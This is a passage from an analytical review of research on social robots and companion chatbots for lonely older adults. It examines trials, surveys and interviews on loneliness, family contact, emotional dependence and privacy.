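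Two features of the trial could have inflated the result. First, participants knew whether they had a robot, so gratitude or expectation may have influenced their answers. Second, SECOM, the Japanese security company that provided the service with the internet company DeNA, paid for the trial, and its staff installed the robots, collected them and handed out the questionnaires. Murayama has also received funding from the company.

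Several precautions reduced the risk of bias. Participants filled in the forms themselves after being asked to be as honest as possible, the analysts did not know who had been in which group, and the company had no part in the analysis or the decision to publish. The UCLA questions also do not mention a robot, unlike the survey behind New York's 95% figure. Some risk remains, which matters because the interval for the effect ends 0.4 points from zero.

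Participants completed the follow-up questionnaire at the end of their four weeks with the robot. The trial therefore does not show whether they stayed less lonely after the robot was gone, or whether the effect would have grown, held steady or worn off with longer use.

### Would an automated robot have done the same?

Murayama and Takase argue that their result probably applies to a wider range of social robots, including automated ones, because many participants described the same experiences as users of automated robots in other studies. These participants found the robot's presence calming, liked its reminders and talked about it with their friends. Part of the service was automatic, including the quizzes and the morning and evening greetings.

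The same paper contains evidence against the argument. Participants said the conversations felt authentic because people had written the replies, and the researchers suggest that this may have helped to reduce loneliness. A 90-year-old woman usually found talking to a robot mechanical, but said that talking with BOCCO was much like talking with a person. For someone who lives alone, most of the comfort might come from knowing that a person has read her message and thought about an answer. An 89-year-old woman was also happy to have talked with her daughter and grandchildren through the robot.

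Users' praise for the robot is also poor evidence of how much lonelier they would have been without it, because two robots can be praised equally and have different effects on loneliness scores. Separating the operators' contribution from the robot's would have required a third group that used the same robot with automated replies.

Among the trials described so far, only the Pepper trial compared an automated talking robot with no robot. The culturally informed version reduced loneliness by roughly 0.29 standard deviations compared with usual care, or 1.4 points on a scale with a standard deviation of about 5. This effect is almost the same as in Tokyo, but the estimate comes from about 20 care-home residents, so the true effect could be zero or several times as large.

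The Tokyo result could therefore plausibly carry over to LLMs, but this is untested. An LLM might do worse than the operators because users know that nobody is listening, or better because it can answer immediately and for as long as the user likes.

### Which participants improved most

In the follow-up paper *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (October 2026), Murayama and Takase looked for the kinds of people whose loneliness fell most. They combined data from the 34 people who had the robot first and 33 from the waiting group who had it later. Loneliness fell by 2.6 points on average while people had the robot, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 13.

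People who had less contact with relatives and friends beforehand improved more, by about 2.1 points for each step down a three-step scale of contact. People who were lonelier than the median at the start improved about 2.5 points more than the rest. The first finding fits the supplement view, under which a companion should most help the people who have the least conversation.

The researchers warn against reading much into either result and describe the findings as ideas for future trials to test. Everyone included had the robot, so the analysis cannot show whether people with little contact benefited more from it or would have improved more anyway. The finding about lonelier people could be due to regression to the mean, or to the starting score being both the predictor and part of the outcome. The team also tested many characteristics without adjusting for the number of tests, in a small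 group, almost all of them very old women.

The paper's regression has the first group improving by 3.2 points *less* than the waiting group, which is hard to reconcile with the original trial. If the 34 people in the first group improved by 3.7 points and all 67 improved by 2.6 on average, the 33 in the waiting group must have improved by only about 1.5 when their turn came. Adjusting for other characteristics can change such a comparison, but a change of more than five points would be surprising, and the two groups may have been labelled the wrong way round. Murayama and Takase call the result difficult to explain and suggest that the different periods may have played a part.

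If the simple averages are right, the same robot helped the second group less than half as much as it helped the first. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance, but it is still a reason to treat 3.1 points as a rough estimate.

### Comparison with human callers

An agency considering a companion chatbot could instead train people to make phone calls. The largest trial of this kind for lonely older people, HEAL-HOA, took place in Hong Kong during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation Among Low-Income Older Adults* (Kwok, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,151 people aged 65 or over who lived alone on low incomes and felt lonely. They had no internet at home, so an app or a robot that needs Wi-Fi could not have reached them.

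The callers were 148 volunteers aged 50 to 70 with 12 hours of training, who had themselves reported feeling lonely. Each participant was assigned to one of three kinds of call and scheduled for eight half-hour calls over four weeks. In behavioural activation, the caller helped the person choose worthwhile activities, plan them and deal with obstacles. In the mindfulness calls, the caller taught exercises in attention and acceptance. In befriending, the caller chatted about the weather, television or the news without teaching anything. Befriending was the control condition and is also the closest human equivalent of what most companion chatbots offer.

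At the end of the four weeks, loneliness had fallen slightly in all three groups, and the differences between them were not significant. Two months later, the behavioural activation and mindfulness groups had kept improving, while the befriending group's score, which had fallen from 51.5 to 50.7 on the 20-item scale, had risen slightly to 50.9. Kwok and colleagues report effect sizes relative to befriending of 0.45 (1.96 points) for behavioural activation and 0.34 (1.49 points) for mindfulness.

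Those effects look too large because they are based on the gaps between the groups' scores at three months, and the behavioural activation group had already scored 1.1 points lower at the start. Compared with the befriending group, the behavioural activation group improved by about 0.9 points more over the three months, and the mindfulness group by about 1.6 points more. The standard deviation was between 7 and 8, so these are effects of roughly 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations.

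After a year the advantage was small however it was calculated. In *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adjusted for starting scores and found that the behavioural activation and mindfulness groups both scored about 0.7 points lower than the befriending group, an effect of 0.11. They also report effects of 0.35 and 0.43 among participants who had improved by at least 2.86 points, the smallest change they think patients would notice. Because that comparison selects people by their outcome, randomisation no longer protects it from bias.

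By then 60.7% of the participants had dropped out, including 70.4% of the mindfulness group, whose callers had been trained late because of pandemic rules. Among people who completed most of their calls, neither kind of teaching differed significantly from befriending at any point. Hong Kong also lifted its strictest distancing rules during the trial, which gave everyone more chances to see other people.

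This 0.11 is not comparable with the Tokyo robot's 0.28, so the two figures are not evidence that the robot works better than a person. The robot's effect is relative to no service and was measured while people still had the robot. The Hong Kong effect is relative to friendly calls and was measured eleven months after the last call. HEAL-HOA had no group without calls, so it cannot show how much friendly calls help. None of the companion trials described here included a group with a human caller.

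The Hong Kong result raises the question of whether friendly conversation with a companion chatbot would have lasting benefits. People who had only friendly conversation stopped improving when the calls stopped, and two months later their remaining gain of about 0.7 points was no longer statistically significant. People who had learned to plan activities or manage their attention went on improving. *Nurse-led pathways for loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, a 2026 review, concludes that the content of calls matters more than their frequency. It also cites a programme of empathetic calls during the pandemic that reduced loneliness over a short period, so friendly attention can help while people are receiving it.

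Unlike a four-week course of calls, a companion chatbot can be used indefinitely. If it helps in the way friendly conversation does, people may stop improving when they stop using it, so the effect of months or years of use matters most. Some of HEAL-HOA's benefit also seems to have come through other people. Tang and colleagues estimate that a stronger social network at six months accounted for 13.5% of the later effect of behavioural activation and 18.0% of that of mindfulness, but they found that a slight unmeasured difference between participants could cancel this estimate.

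There is also much more evidence on human help for lonely older people. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of mechanistic loneliness interventions for older adults* covers 35 randomised trials with 5,291 participants, compared with three trials and 190 people in Gou and colleagues' analysis of loneliness.

### Registered trials

ElliQ, the table-top robot that New York gives out, has been tested in a randomised trial. The registry entry, *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, describes a joint project between Baycrest, a Canadian centre for ageing, and a provider of homes for older people in San Francisco. The plan was to recruit 100 people aged 70 or over who lived alone and used little technology. Half would have the robot for eight weeks while the other half waited, and then the groups would swap.

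This design could fill two gaps in the New York evidence because it includes a control group and a follow-up with the first group about two months after the robot has left. The researchers also planned to interview relatives and friends who cared for the participants. The trial enrolled 54 people, and its registry entry (NCT03972787) lists it as completed but gives no results. With about 27 people in each group, it would probably miss an effect as small as the one in Tokyo.

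Two other registered trials test robots for narrower purposes. Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being (RoSEW)* gave 60 people a LOVOT, a robot that responds with movements and sounds. One group's robot is muted and reacts only when someone touches or otherwise triggers it, while the other group's approaches people, follows them and responds to noises. Neither version holds a conversation, but the comparison is relevant to ElliQ and the Hyodol doll, whose makers assume that a companion should start interactions.

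The other trial, *Impacts of Kebbi Robot Intervention for Older Adults with Mild Dementia* (2024), takes place in long-term care. According to a listing on Syfrah, it compares three half-hour sessions a week for 12 weeks with usual activities, and its measures include the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The researchers will question the residents again a month after the sessions end.

The South Korean trial of automated care calls comes closer to testing an LLM companion with older people. Its calls are short and keep returning to health, so its result will apply more directly to check-in services than to open-ended conversation with chat apps.

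## What happens to contact with family

Researchers know much less about companions' effect on family contact than about their effect on loneliness. None of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed used a validated measure of social isolation, although researchers in neighbouring fields often measure it alongside loneliness. The reviewers suggest that their field may favour questionnaires about feelings, or that it has no agreed objective measure of social connection.

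Studies of isolation have appeared since, with mixed results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had a care robot. Isolation decreased more in the robot group, but in interviews participants credited the robot's company, a restored daily routine and greater self-confidence rather than contact with relatives. In an eight-week experiment with 110 people living alone, those who felt more strongly that a dementia-prevention chatbot was a social presence were not significantly less isolated. Isolation also covers contact with friends and neighbours, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about family contact.

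### The contact count in the Tokyo trial

The most direct evidence comes from the four-week Tokyo trial of an operator-mediated robot. Murayama and Takase asked about meetings and calls, both with relatives and with friends and neighbours, and added the four answers into one monthly total.

The total number of contacts barely changed, going from 36.6 to 36.8 a month in the robot group and from 37.3 to 37.4 in the waiting group, a difference-in-difference of 0.1 (95% confidence interval −7.6 to 7.8). Over the same four weeks, loneliness fell more in the robot group than in the waiting group. Participants averaged more than one contact a day both before and after, but had still been lonely enough to qualify for the trial.

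With an estimate of 0.1, no change is the best single guess, since values close to zero fit the data better than values near the ends of the interval. However, the interval is too wide to prove that the robot had no effect on people's social contact. It excludes large changes, such as a halving of contact (a loss of about 18 a month), but not a loss or gain of seven contacts a month, about a fifth of the total. If every robot user had lost a weekly phone call, or 4.3 contacts a month, this trial would probably not have detected it.

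The interval is wide because people's answers varied so much. Even in the waiting group, which had received no intervention, individual changes had a standard deviation of 14 contacts a month. With that much variation, a trial would need about 210 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss of a weekly call, and the Tokyo trial had 34.

Some of the variation probably comes from the answer options. Changing one answer from "2–3 times a week" to "4–5 times a week" adds almost nine contacts to a person's monthly total, but the total stays the same if her daughter calls six days a week instead of seven, because both frequencies fall under the same answer.

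The average could also hide opposite changes. If the robot made some people more socially connected and others less, individual changes should vary more in the robot group. They did, with a standard deviation of 17.5 against 14.0, but chance could easily produce that gap in groups this small. Because the total combines relatives and friends, a fall in calls from a son could also be offset by a rise in calls to a neighbour.

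The count may also have missed contact made through the robot. The four questions ask about meeting and phoning people, so the 89-year-old woman who was happy to have talked with her daughter and grandchildren through the robot may not have counted those conversations. If her daughter had sent messages instead of phoning, the woman's score would have fallen even though the two were in touch as often as before. Only five of the 42 comments that the researchers coded concerned social interaction, however, while 17 concerned emotional support from the robot itself.

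A companion chatbot could change contact with family by carrying messages and calls, prompting the user to ring someone, giving relatives something to talk about, or taking the place of a visit. These effects could offset each other, so the total amount of contact could stay the same even if all of them occurred.

### Carrying messages and calls

Chen and colleagues distinguish technology that connects people with those they already know from technology that offers an automated partner. Many companions do both, so it is hard to tell why their users feel less lonely. For example, a woman who video-calls her grandson on a smart speaker every evening may feel less lonely because of the calls rather than the automated companion.

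That problem affects *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults* (Jones, Yan and colleagues, 2024), a 12-week study of Amazon's voice assistant. The 34 participants had an average age of 77 and lived alone in independent-living facilities in the United States. Sixteen got an Echo Show, which has a screen and can make video calls, and 18 got an Echo Dot, which has only sound. Everyone followed a daily routine of at least half an hour that included greetings, music, riddles, a guessing game and calls to people they already knew.

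Loneliness in the combined group fell by the equivalent of 4 points on the 20-item UCLA scale, from 37 to 33. The median drop was 9 points with video and 3 with sound alone. Perceived social support, meaning how much people feel they can rely on others, rose by a median of 0.76 points on a 1-to-7 scale with video and 0.25 with sound alone.

Seeing relatives' faces may help, and the researchers mention facial expressions and body language, but they rely more on a theory of learning that people process information better when they both see and hear it. Their data cannot show which explanation is right. The software sorted every command into categories, including phone calls, but the published comparison between the groups uses the questionnaires, so it does not show whether the people with screens made more calls or just enjoyed them more.

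Jones and colleagues also gave everyone in a facility the same model, to stop neighbours from comparing notes, so the effect of a livelier social calendar in one building could be mistaken for the effect of its device. The study had no comparison group without a device, and it ran just after American cities had relaxed their COVID-19 restrictions, when visits were probably picking up anyway. The figures are inconsistent too. The averages before and after imply that support rose by 0.21, but the changes reported for the two groups average 0.46.

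The scale measures perceived support rather than contact. Satake and colleagues point out that it is subjective, and a person can feel better supported by a family that calls no more often than before. People whose sense of support rose more tended to become less lonely (a correlation of −0.39 across all 34), which the researchers take to mean that support reduced loneliness. The effect could as easily run the other way, since a person who feels less lonely may think more warmly of her children.

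In a Japanese experiment, *The effect of empathy on remote social connections via paired robots*, Suzuki, Imaoka and colleagues (2025) gave each of ten pairs of parents and adult children who lived apart two small linked robots for about a week. When one person touched their robot's head, both robots raised their right hands. When the other person responded, both raised their left hands, and the pair could not exchange another signal until five the next morning. These robots do not converse, so they are not companion chatbots, but the experiment shows what a simple signal between relatives can do.

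Of the 20 participants, 13 said they thought of the other person "very much" when the reply came. All 20 said they thought about the other person more than before, nine of them much more. The question offered only "much more", "a little more" and "less", with no option for participants who thought about the other person as much as before, so the unanimous result is weaker evidence than it seems.

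The clearer finding is that more empathetic participants benefited more. Eleven of the 12 people who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire thought of the other person "very much" on receiving a reply, compared with two of the eight who scored lower. One of the more empathetic participants took a missing reply to mean that the other person was busy. A less empathetic one said of the reply, "I could confirm my partner was alive." The researchers also asked whether the pair had begun to call, email and text each other more often. Answers did not differ with empathy, and because the study had no control group and participants used the robots for only a week, it could not show whether the robots changed how often families spoke.

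### Prompting the user to call someone

A companion that starts conversations can suggest phoning a relative. ElliQ, for example, encourages users to connect with family and friends as part of its daily small talk and reminders, according to *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*.

The figure that people cite for this benefit comes from the survey of 173 ElliQ users that the robot itself presented. Broadbent and colleagues report that 56% of them agreed or strongly agreed that the robot helped them connect to other people. That is about 97 people, or 35% of the 278 whom the company invited to respond. More of the users, 80%, agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot.

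Demaitre later wrote that 56% of users had reported an increase in their connections with others, and took this to suggest that robots can help people engage with one another and need not replace human contact. But the survey did not measure an increase. A user could agree that ElliQ helped her connect because she made her usual Sunday call on its screen instead of on the phone. The survey item also did not measure whether anyone had less contact than before, so the result is not evidence against ElliQ replacing human contact.

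Prompts may still work. In the Echo study, participants received written instructions on when to call someone, and perceived support rose, but the instructions came from researchers, not the device. The scoping review also describes interviews with 18 older people whose children had left home. Some of these parents used AI chatbots to help them reconnect with others online and offline. In several studies, however, older people found it intrusive or patronising when robots spoke unprompted. A suggestion to call a son is likely to be among the more delicate ones, particularly if he rarely answers.

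It would be fairly simple to test whether a companion's suggestions to call relatives lead to more calls. Researchers could give everyone the same companion, switch on the suggestions for a random half, and compare the number of calls. None of the studies described here has done so.

### Something to talk about

Relatives who phone every week can run out of news, and a talking robot can give them something new to discuss. In Tokyo, an 84-year-old woman introduced the robot to her friends and it became a topic of conversation. Suzuki and colleagues asked their pairs whether they had talked about the robots, but here too they compared only the more and less empathetic participants, and found no difference.

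I would expect the novelty to fade, but no one has followed families for long enough to see it.

 Families may simply get used to the device, as they do to a new television.

Devices also create work for relatives, and that work is a form of contact. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) looks back on ten-week trials of smart speakers with 26 pairs, each made up of an older person with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner. Care partners set up most of the personalised functions, such as reminders, and tended to do this work themselves instead of teaching the older person the exact commands. The speaker may have been a joint project for some pairs and an extra chore for others.

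### Replacing visits

If chatbots displace family contact, the older person or, as the Korean nurse feared, relatives could be the first to cut back. The Tokyo trial is weak evidence on relatives' behaviour because it was small and because a family that visits every other Sunday is unlikely to change the habit within four weeks.

Relatives' views on the idea are better documented. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, Tian, Dunn and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 only children living in Europe whose parents lived elsewhere, 22 of them in China. The interviews averaged about two hours and covered wearable devices, home sensors, cameras and a robot for company and assistance.

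Most of the adult children in the study rejected the idea that a machine could stand in for them. One man feared that if he brought his parents a robot, they would take it to mean "I don't want to care about you anymore". Another participant said he would find it easier to entrust his parents to a paid carer, because he could imagine the carer's work as his own, but not a robot's, and this would ease his regret at being away. His answer suggests that delegating care can relieve a sense of duty, but that the relief depends on who or what provides the care.

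Others were more open to a robot, especially for a parent whose husband or wife had died. They thought it could tell stories or fill some of the silence, and some preferred one that did not look human, because a parent would not mistake it for a substitute. Several thought their parents would be better off drinking tea or playing chess with other older people.

These views are a poor predictor of behaviour. The interviewees were discussing technology for future care plans, and few people would tell an interviewer that they hoped to visit their mother less. They also lived so far away that money and time already limited their visits, so a robot could replace few of them. The study excluded sons and daughters who live nearby, including those who visit partly out of duty and might visit less if a robot kept their parent company.

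Care partners in a study by Zubatiy and colleagues felt less burdened when they managed to hand a task over to the smart speaker. This relief does not necessarily lead to fewer visits. A daughter who no longer has to ask about pills might call less often, or she might call just as often and talk about something else.

### Reports to relatives

Some companions, including the Hyodol doll and Naver's check-in calls, tell third parties how the user is doing. Broadbent and colleagues describe a weekly summary of ElliQ's records that patients can share with their doctors. The robot's terms of service include consent to collecting the data and sharing it with partner organisations.

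Relatives who live far away have the most to gain. One man, an only child, said that if he learned of an emergency at his parents' home, he could call friends nearby and tell them whether the problem was blood pressure or a slow heartbeat. Others doubted that a child abroad could do enough with such health data to justify the intrusion, and one imagined a parent objecting, "You are my child, not my doctor."

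The drawbacks of monitoring fall on parents, who may not know they are being monitored. A couple of participants would install sensors against a parent's wishes or in secret if the parent were very ill or had dementia, though many others considered that disrespectful. One thought his parents' refusal might only mean that they did not want to be a burden, a belief that could help justify installing the device anyway. Tian and colleagues did not interview any parents, so the study lacks the views of the people who would be monitored.

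The participants also discussed compromises. Some wanted parents to be able to switch the device off, and one suggested putting sensors only in risky places such as the bathroom. Most rejected blurring the camera's picture because they would still know whom they were watching, and one said blurring would only make his parents seem further away.

The problem is worse with a companion, because people confide in it. A fall sensor can report that a woman is on the floor, but a doll that records conversations could reveal to her son that she feels neglected by him. If she knows this, she may stop talking freely, which would make the doll less useful as company and its reports less accurate. With Suzuki and colleagues' robots, one touch a day reveals almost nothing except that the other person is up and about. That would be most of the reassurance many adult children want.

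However, more privacy can make for a worse companion. Zubatiy and colleagues told participants not to reveal important personal details to the smart speaker because the data would go to Google. But the participants wanted it to remember earlier conversations and respond with empathy. When one mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary and asked for gift ideas, the speaker replied that it did not know how to help.

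Reports from a companion chatbot to relatives could increase or reduce family contact. Tian and colleagues note the concern that carers may visit less once monitoring gives them enough information. But a message that a mother has slept badly for three nights also gives her daughter a reason to ring. To learn which is more common, researchers would have to compare families who receive reports with families whose parent uses the same companion without them.

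### How to measure family contact

A better measure would start with how often contact happens, but count relatives separately from friends, and visits separately from calls and messages. Existing scales do some of this. The LSNS-6, for example, has a separate family score from 0 to 15, and *Creation and verification of a predictive nomogram model*, a study of social isolation in China, treats a score below 6 as isolation from family. Because that score counts relatives rather than contacts, researchers also need to count the contacts themselves, including any made through the companion.

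Device logs can record some family contact without relying on memory, but they are incomplete. If a man moves his Sunday call from the telephone to the robot, the robot's log shows a new contact even though the amount of contact has not changed. Counts of how often people use the companion cannot substitute for counts of family contact. In a 20-week study of medication reminders that Zubatiy and colleagues describe, about 38% of user interactions arose from misunderstandings between the person and the device.

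Researchers should also record who started each contact. Suppose a mother rings her son four times a month and he rings her eight times. She then gets a companion chatbot that suggests calling him, and he worries less because she has company. Now she rings ten times and he rings twice. The total is still 12, so counting calls alone would miss that the companion led her to ring more and him to ring less.

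Researchers need to ask about the quality of contact separately, because a short call to check on medication and an hour of gossip each count as one contact. After a sample of calls, they could ask whether the person felt listened to, talked about anything besides health and looked forward to the next call. Asking about particular calls should work better than asking whether the robot has improved family life, which invites polite answers, as ElliQ's survey did.

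Finally, relatives should answer the same questions as the older person. Zubatiy and colleagues found that each party had a different idea of success. A son may be relieved to get a daily report while his mother feels that he has stopped asking how she is. Suzuki and colleagues questioned both parent and child. *Feasibility and Acceptability of Collaborative Augmented Reality for Older Adults and Companions*, the protocol for a trial of a different technology, also includes the same kinds of questions about social networks and loneliness for older people and the companions who take part with them. Relatives who agree to take part will tend to be those still in touch, so researchers should ask for a relative's details before anyone receives a companion chatbot and report how many relatives refuse or cannot be reached. A study of displacement especially needs to record relatives who answer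 at the start but have dropped out of contact six months later.

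## Surveys, usage records, interviews and case reports

Many older people who talk to a chatbot for company found the app themselves or had a grandchild install it. Trials in which researchers hand out devices do not reach these people, so most of what is known about them comes from questionnaires, device logs and interviews. These sources also supply nearly all the evidence on users' attachment to chatbots and boredom with them. Rare cases of serious harm usually become known only when a family talks to a reporter.

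### The Guangzhou survey

Chen and colleagues published their survey of 427 people in Guangzhou in November 2026. The respondents were 71 on average and 16% lived alone, so they were younger and less solitary than the participants in the Tokyo trial. Of the 168 who used AI for company, 141 used Doubao, and about a quarter had help operating the app. Sixty-one used it for company less than once a week, and 43 did so on five or more days a week.

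Users were less lonely than non-users, averaging 5.01 against 5.87 on the three-item UCLA scale, which runs from 3 to 9. They also had fewer human ties, scoring 14.4 on the LSNS-6 against 16.6 for non-users. People with few ties tend to be lonelier, so the researchers compared people with equal LSNS-6 scores, and also adjusted for age, education, income, health, recent bereavement and confidence with smartphone apps. The gap for someone with average ties was then 1.175 points (95% confidence interval 0.891 to 1.459), compared with 0.86 before adjustment.

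The gap was widest among people with the fewest ties:

| LSNS-6 score | Non-users' loneliness | Users' loneliness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (lower quartile) | 6.668 | 5.059 | 1.610 |
| 16 (median) | 6.009 | 4.868 | 1.140 |
| 20 (upper quartile) | 5.349 | 4.678 | 0.671 |

These figures come from a regression in which the gap changes steadily with the number of ties:

gap = 1.175 − 0.587 × (LSNS-6 score − 15.7) ÷ 5

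The 0.587 is an interaction, a measure of how much one factor (ties) alters the relationship between two others (app use and loneliness). The loneliness gap between users and non-users narrows by 0.587 for every five extra points on the LSNS-6 and disappears at a score of about 26. Five extra points went with 0.82 points less loneliness among non-users but only 0.24 points less among users. So having few confidants was linked much more strongly to loneliness among non-users, as the supplement view predicts.

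The 1.175-point gap is large enough to be a reason for caution. It equals 0.70 standard deviations (1.175 / 1.67), two and a half times the 0.28 from the Tokyo trial, where trained operators answered around the clock. It is also larger than the 0.86-point gap between recently bereaved respondents and the rest. An app seems unlikely to make this much difference when more than a third of its users use it less than once a week.

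If the app were responsible for lower loneliness, one would also expect the heaviest users to be the least lonely, but each step up the survey's three levels of frequency was associated with a negligible 0.03 points more loneliness (interval −0.27 to 0.34). This does not rule out a benefit, because lonelier people may open the app more often, which would hide it.

### Who takes up an app

A one-time survey cannot show whether the companion made its users less lonely or whether less lonely people were more likely to take it up. The users in Guangzhou differed from the non-users in ways that make the second explanation plausible. They were more confident with smartphone apps, and 18% had no more than primary education, compared with 31% of non-users. Chen and colleagues adjusted for both differences, but not for earlier loneliness, reasons for trying the app or the quality of people's relationships,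 which they had not measured.

An unmeasured difference in temperament can make an ineffective app appear to reduce loneliness. In an invented example, 80 people have few ties. Forty are cheerful and score 5 for loneliness, and 40 are gloomy and score 7. If 30 of the cheerful people and 10 of the gloomy ones try the app, and it has no effect on anyone, users average 5.5 and non-users 6.5.

The same process could produce the interaction. Among people with many ties, family and friends may cheer up the gloomy ones, so that they score 5.5 instead of 7. If uptake follows the same pattern, the gap among these people is only 0.25. An app with no effect would then appear to help people with the fewest ties the most.

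The survey counted people as non-users if they had tried an app, found it no comfort and deleted it more than three months earlier, which could add to the gap.

Chen and colleagues also mention that well-connected people may already score so low that there is little room for a difference. This probably explains only part of the pattern, since non-users in the upper quartile still averaged 5.3 on a scale that starts at 3. The interaction also held when the researchers looked only at whether people scored 6 or more.

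Surveying the same older adults more than once would show whether new chatbot users were already less lonely before they started. Repeated surveys of adults of all ages can show this.

### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence is reliance on a companion marked by distress when it is unavailable or difficulty limiting its use. Chen and colleagues measured it by asking the 168 users to rate four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "I find it difficult to stop or limit my conversations with AI", and another was about feeling unsettled when the usual app was unavailable. The average score was 2.69, slightly toward disagreement.

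Each extra point of dependence was associated with 0.752 more points of loneliness (interval 0.493 to 1.010). The association held after the researchers accounted for how often people used the app and how many human ties they had, so dependence is not the same as heavy use. For example, two people may both chat every morning, but one doesn't miss the app on holiday while the other panics when it goes down.

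This association could arise in several ways. Lonely people may come to depend on the app because they have nobody else to calm them. Dependence may instead deepen loneliness by reducing contact with other people, though Chen and colleagues did not measure whether users saw less of anyone. Depression, which the survey did not measure either, could cause both loneliness and dependence. The survey's wording makes this last explanation more likely. It includes statements about relying on AI to calm down when upset and struggling to manage emotions without it, and people who are often upset have more occasion to agree with both.

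Users were less lonely than non-users on average, but dependent users were lonelier than other users. If an average user scores 1.175 points lower on loneliness than a comparable non-user, and each point of dependence adds 0.752, the advantage disappears at about 1.6 points above average dependence, or a score of about 4.3 out of 5. If dependence scores follow a bell curve, roughly 4% of users, or six of the 168, score at least that high. This calculation combines two separate regressions, so it is only an illustration, but it suggests that a favourable average could hide a small group of users who are at least as lonely as non-users.

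The four statements are new, and nobody has checked them against an established measure of dependence or tested them separately on older people. Chen and colleagues advise against using the score to diagnose anyone. They suggest that staff in community services ask people whether they find the conversations hard to end and whether they become distressed when the app is unavailable.

### Frequent users in South Korea

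A study can avoid some of these problems by comparing people who have the same device but differ in how much they use it. Park and Kim (2022) did this with 291 older South Koreans who lived alone and had an AI smart speaker, questioning them twice, two months apart. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, loneliness fell among frequent users, and depression fell among both frequent and intermittent users.

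Park and Kim knew how lonely people were at the start, so their study improves on a single survey. Frequent users could not appear to improve merely because they had always been less lonely. But their loneliness could still have been changing differently for reasons unrelated to the speaker. Two widows might have the same score in March. One is recovering from her grief, so she starts seeing friends again and asks the speaker for songs while she cooks. The other's grief is deepening, and she doesn't use the speaker. By May the first woman is a frequent user and less lonely, even if the speaker did not help.

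Illness can have the same effect, since someone who spends three weeks in hospital uses the speaker less and may well come home lonelier. Depression may have fallen among intermittent users because a little use is enough, or because of something that affected everybody, such as the season or the researchers' attention.

Frequent use also means different things on different devices. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* (2024), a study of logs from the Hyodol doll, reports that users can pet the doll, hold its hand or touch its ears to choose songs, quizzes and exercises. Jung and colleagues recorded how often users stroked or tapped the doll, how often they started a free chat, which content they played and how they answered its daily health questions. Someone who pats the doll thirty times a day without speaking and someone who talks to it for an hour each evening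 could both count as heavy users. The doll also asks people to hold its hand after they take their medicine, so someone on three daily prescriptions may log more contact than a healthier user who likes the doll just as much.

The Hyodol researchers sorted users into three engagement profiles instead of relying on a single count of use, but they found no change in loneliness distinguishable from chance. Even a clear result would have shown only which kinds of people improved, not whether moving someone from one profile to another would help.

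*Who is left behind?*, the study of Naver's check-in calls in rural Jeongeup, found that people with lower incomes or more trouble with daily activities may struggle to engage with the calls. Poverty and disability are also plausible causes of loneliness, so comparing frequent with infrequent users would make the calls look more helpful than they are.

The bias could also run the other way. The same study suggests the calls may suit people who live alone, have more depressive symptoms and have little access to digital technology. If such people answer most of the calls, frequent users could look lonelier than the rest even when the calls help them.

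### Interviews about check-in calls

Interviews can show what people like and dislike about a companion, though they cannot measure its effects. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest interview study of an LLM service for isolated people. It examines CareCall, Naver's check-in service, as the city of Seoul ran it in the summer of 2022.

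The study had 34 participants. The researchers interviewed ten developers, five of the workers who monitored the calls and five users, and they watched focus groups with 14 users. They recruited those five users from the focus groups, so there may have been only 14 different users. Users were in their fifties and sixties, and 12 of the 14 in the focus groups were men. All lived alone, and most people in the pilot received income support. The city had invited only people who answered their calls regularly. Two of the four authors worked for Naver, and a third did the research as an intern there.

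These users liked being asked how they were. One man was grateful for caring questions that came "as if they were my wife", and liked it when the system showed interest in his drawing. Another participant, who had lost their job the year before and had hardly anyone to talk to, liked being asked about health.

Some participants preferred the AI because it was not a person. One said that friends who called might suggest dinner, which depression made unwelcome, and that it was uncomfortable to refuse. Talking to the AI involved no such pressure. Another felt sorry for the public officers who had to call at weekends. This relief could help someone through a bad month, but it might also be how the AI begins to displace contact with friends, whose invitations could get that person out of the house.

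The human staff may have provided some of the comfort. One monitoring worker recalled that a few people cried when she rang them herself and said they would not otherwise have spoken that day. Seoul's welfare and health officers also continued their existing calls during the pilot, so the AI supplemented human contact.

The main complaint was that CareCall forgot everything between calls. A participant who had mentioned a backache expected CareCall to ask about it on the next call, but it did not. It kept asking people who could barely walk whether they had exercised. Other users grew tired of stock replies such as "Oh, I see". Naver later gave CareCall a memory of earlier calls. Users then told it more about their health and found it more familiar, but the memory also raised privacy concerns.

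Privacy was an issue even without the memory. Each worker monitored 20 to 28 people by listening to recordings of their calls, and one said he had come to understand each person's circumstances well. Staff learned from the recordings that some users had been in hospital. But a person who thinks of the call as a chat with a machine also has a human listener. Participants had consented to the collection of health information when they enrolled, but they may not be thinking of that consent when they talk about a marriage or a debt.

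Many users also wanted CareCall to detect emergencies and call for help, but the developers refused to promise this because they considered even one missed emergency unacceptable. One user had signed up for every available check-up call out of fear of dying alone.

### Robots and chatbots that seem human

In *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (2026), Satake, who also led the review of 17 studies, tested an LLM robot with two groups. In London, 17 older people tried it in focus groups. In Osaka, eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia) had it at home for a week and were then interviewed.

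Both groups saw some value in the robot for lonely people, but they cared a good deal about how it conversed, and mentioned slow answers, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversations. They also wanted to be able to control it. They worried about who would hold their data and, like relatives in other studies, about whether such robots would replace human contact. The study looked at whether people would accept the robot and did not test whether it relieved loneliness, and a week at home is too short to find out when people would tire of it.

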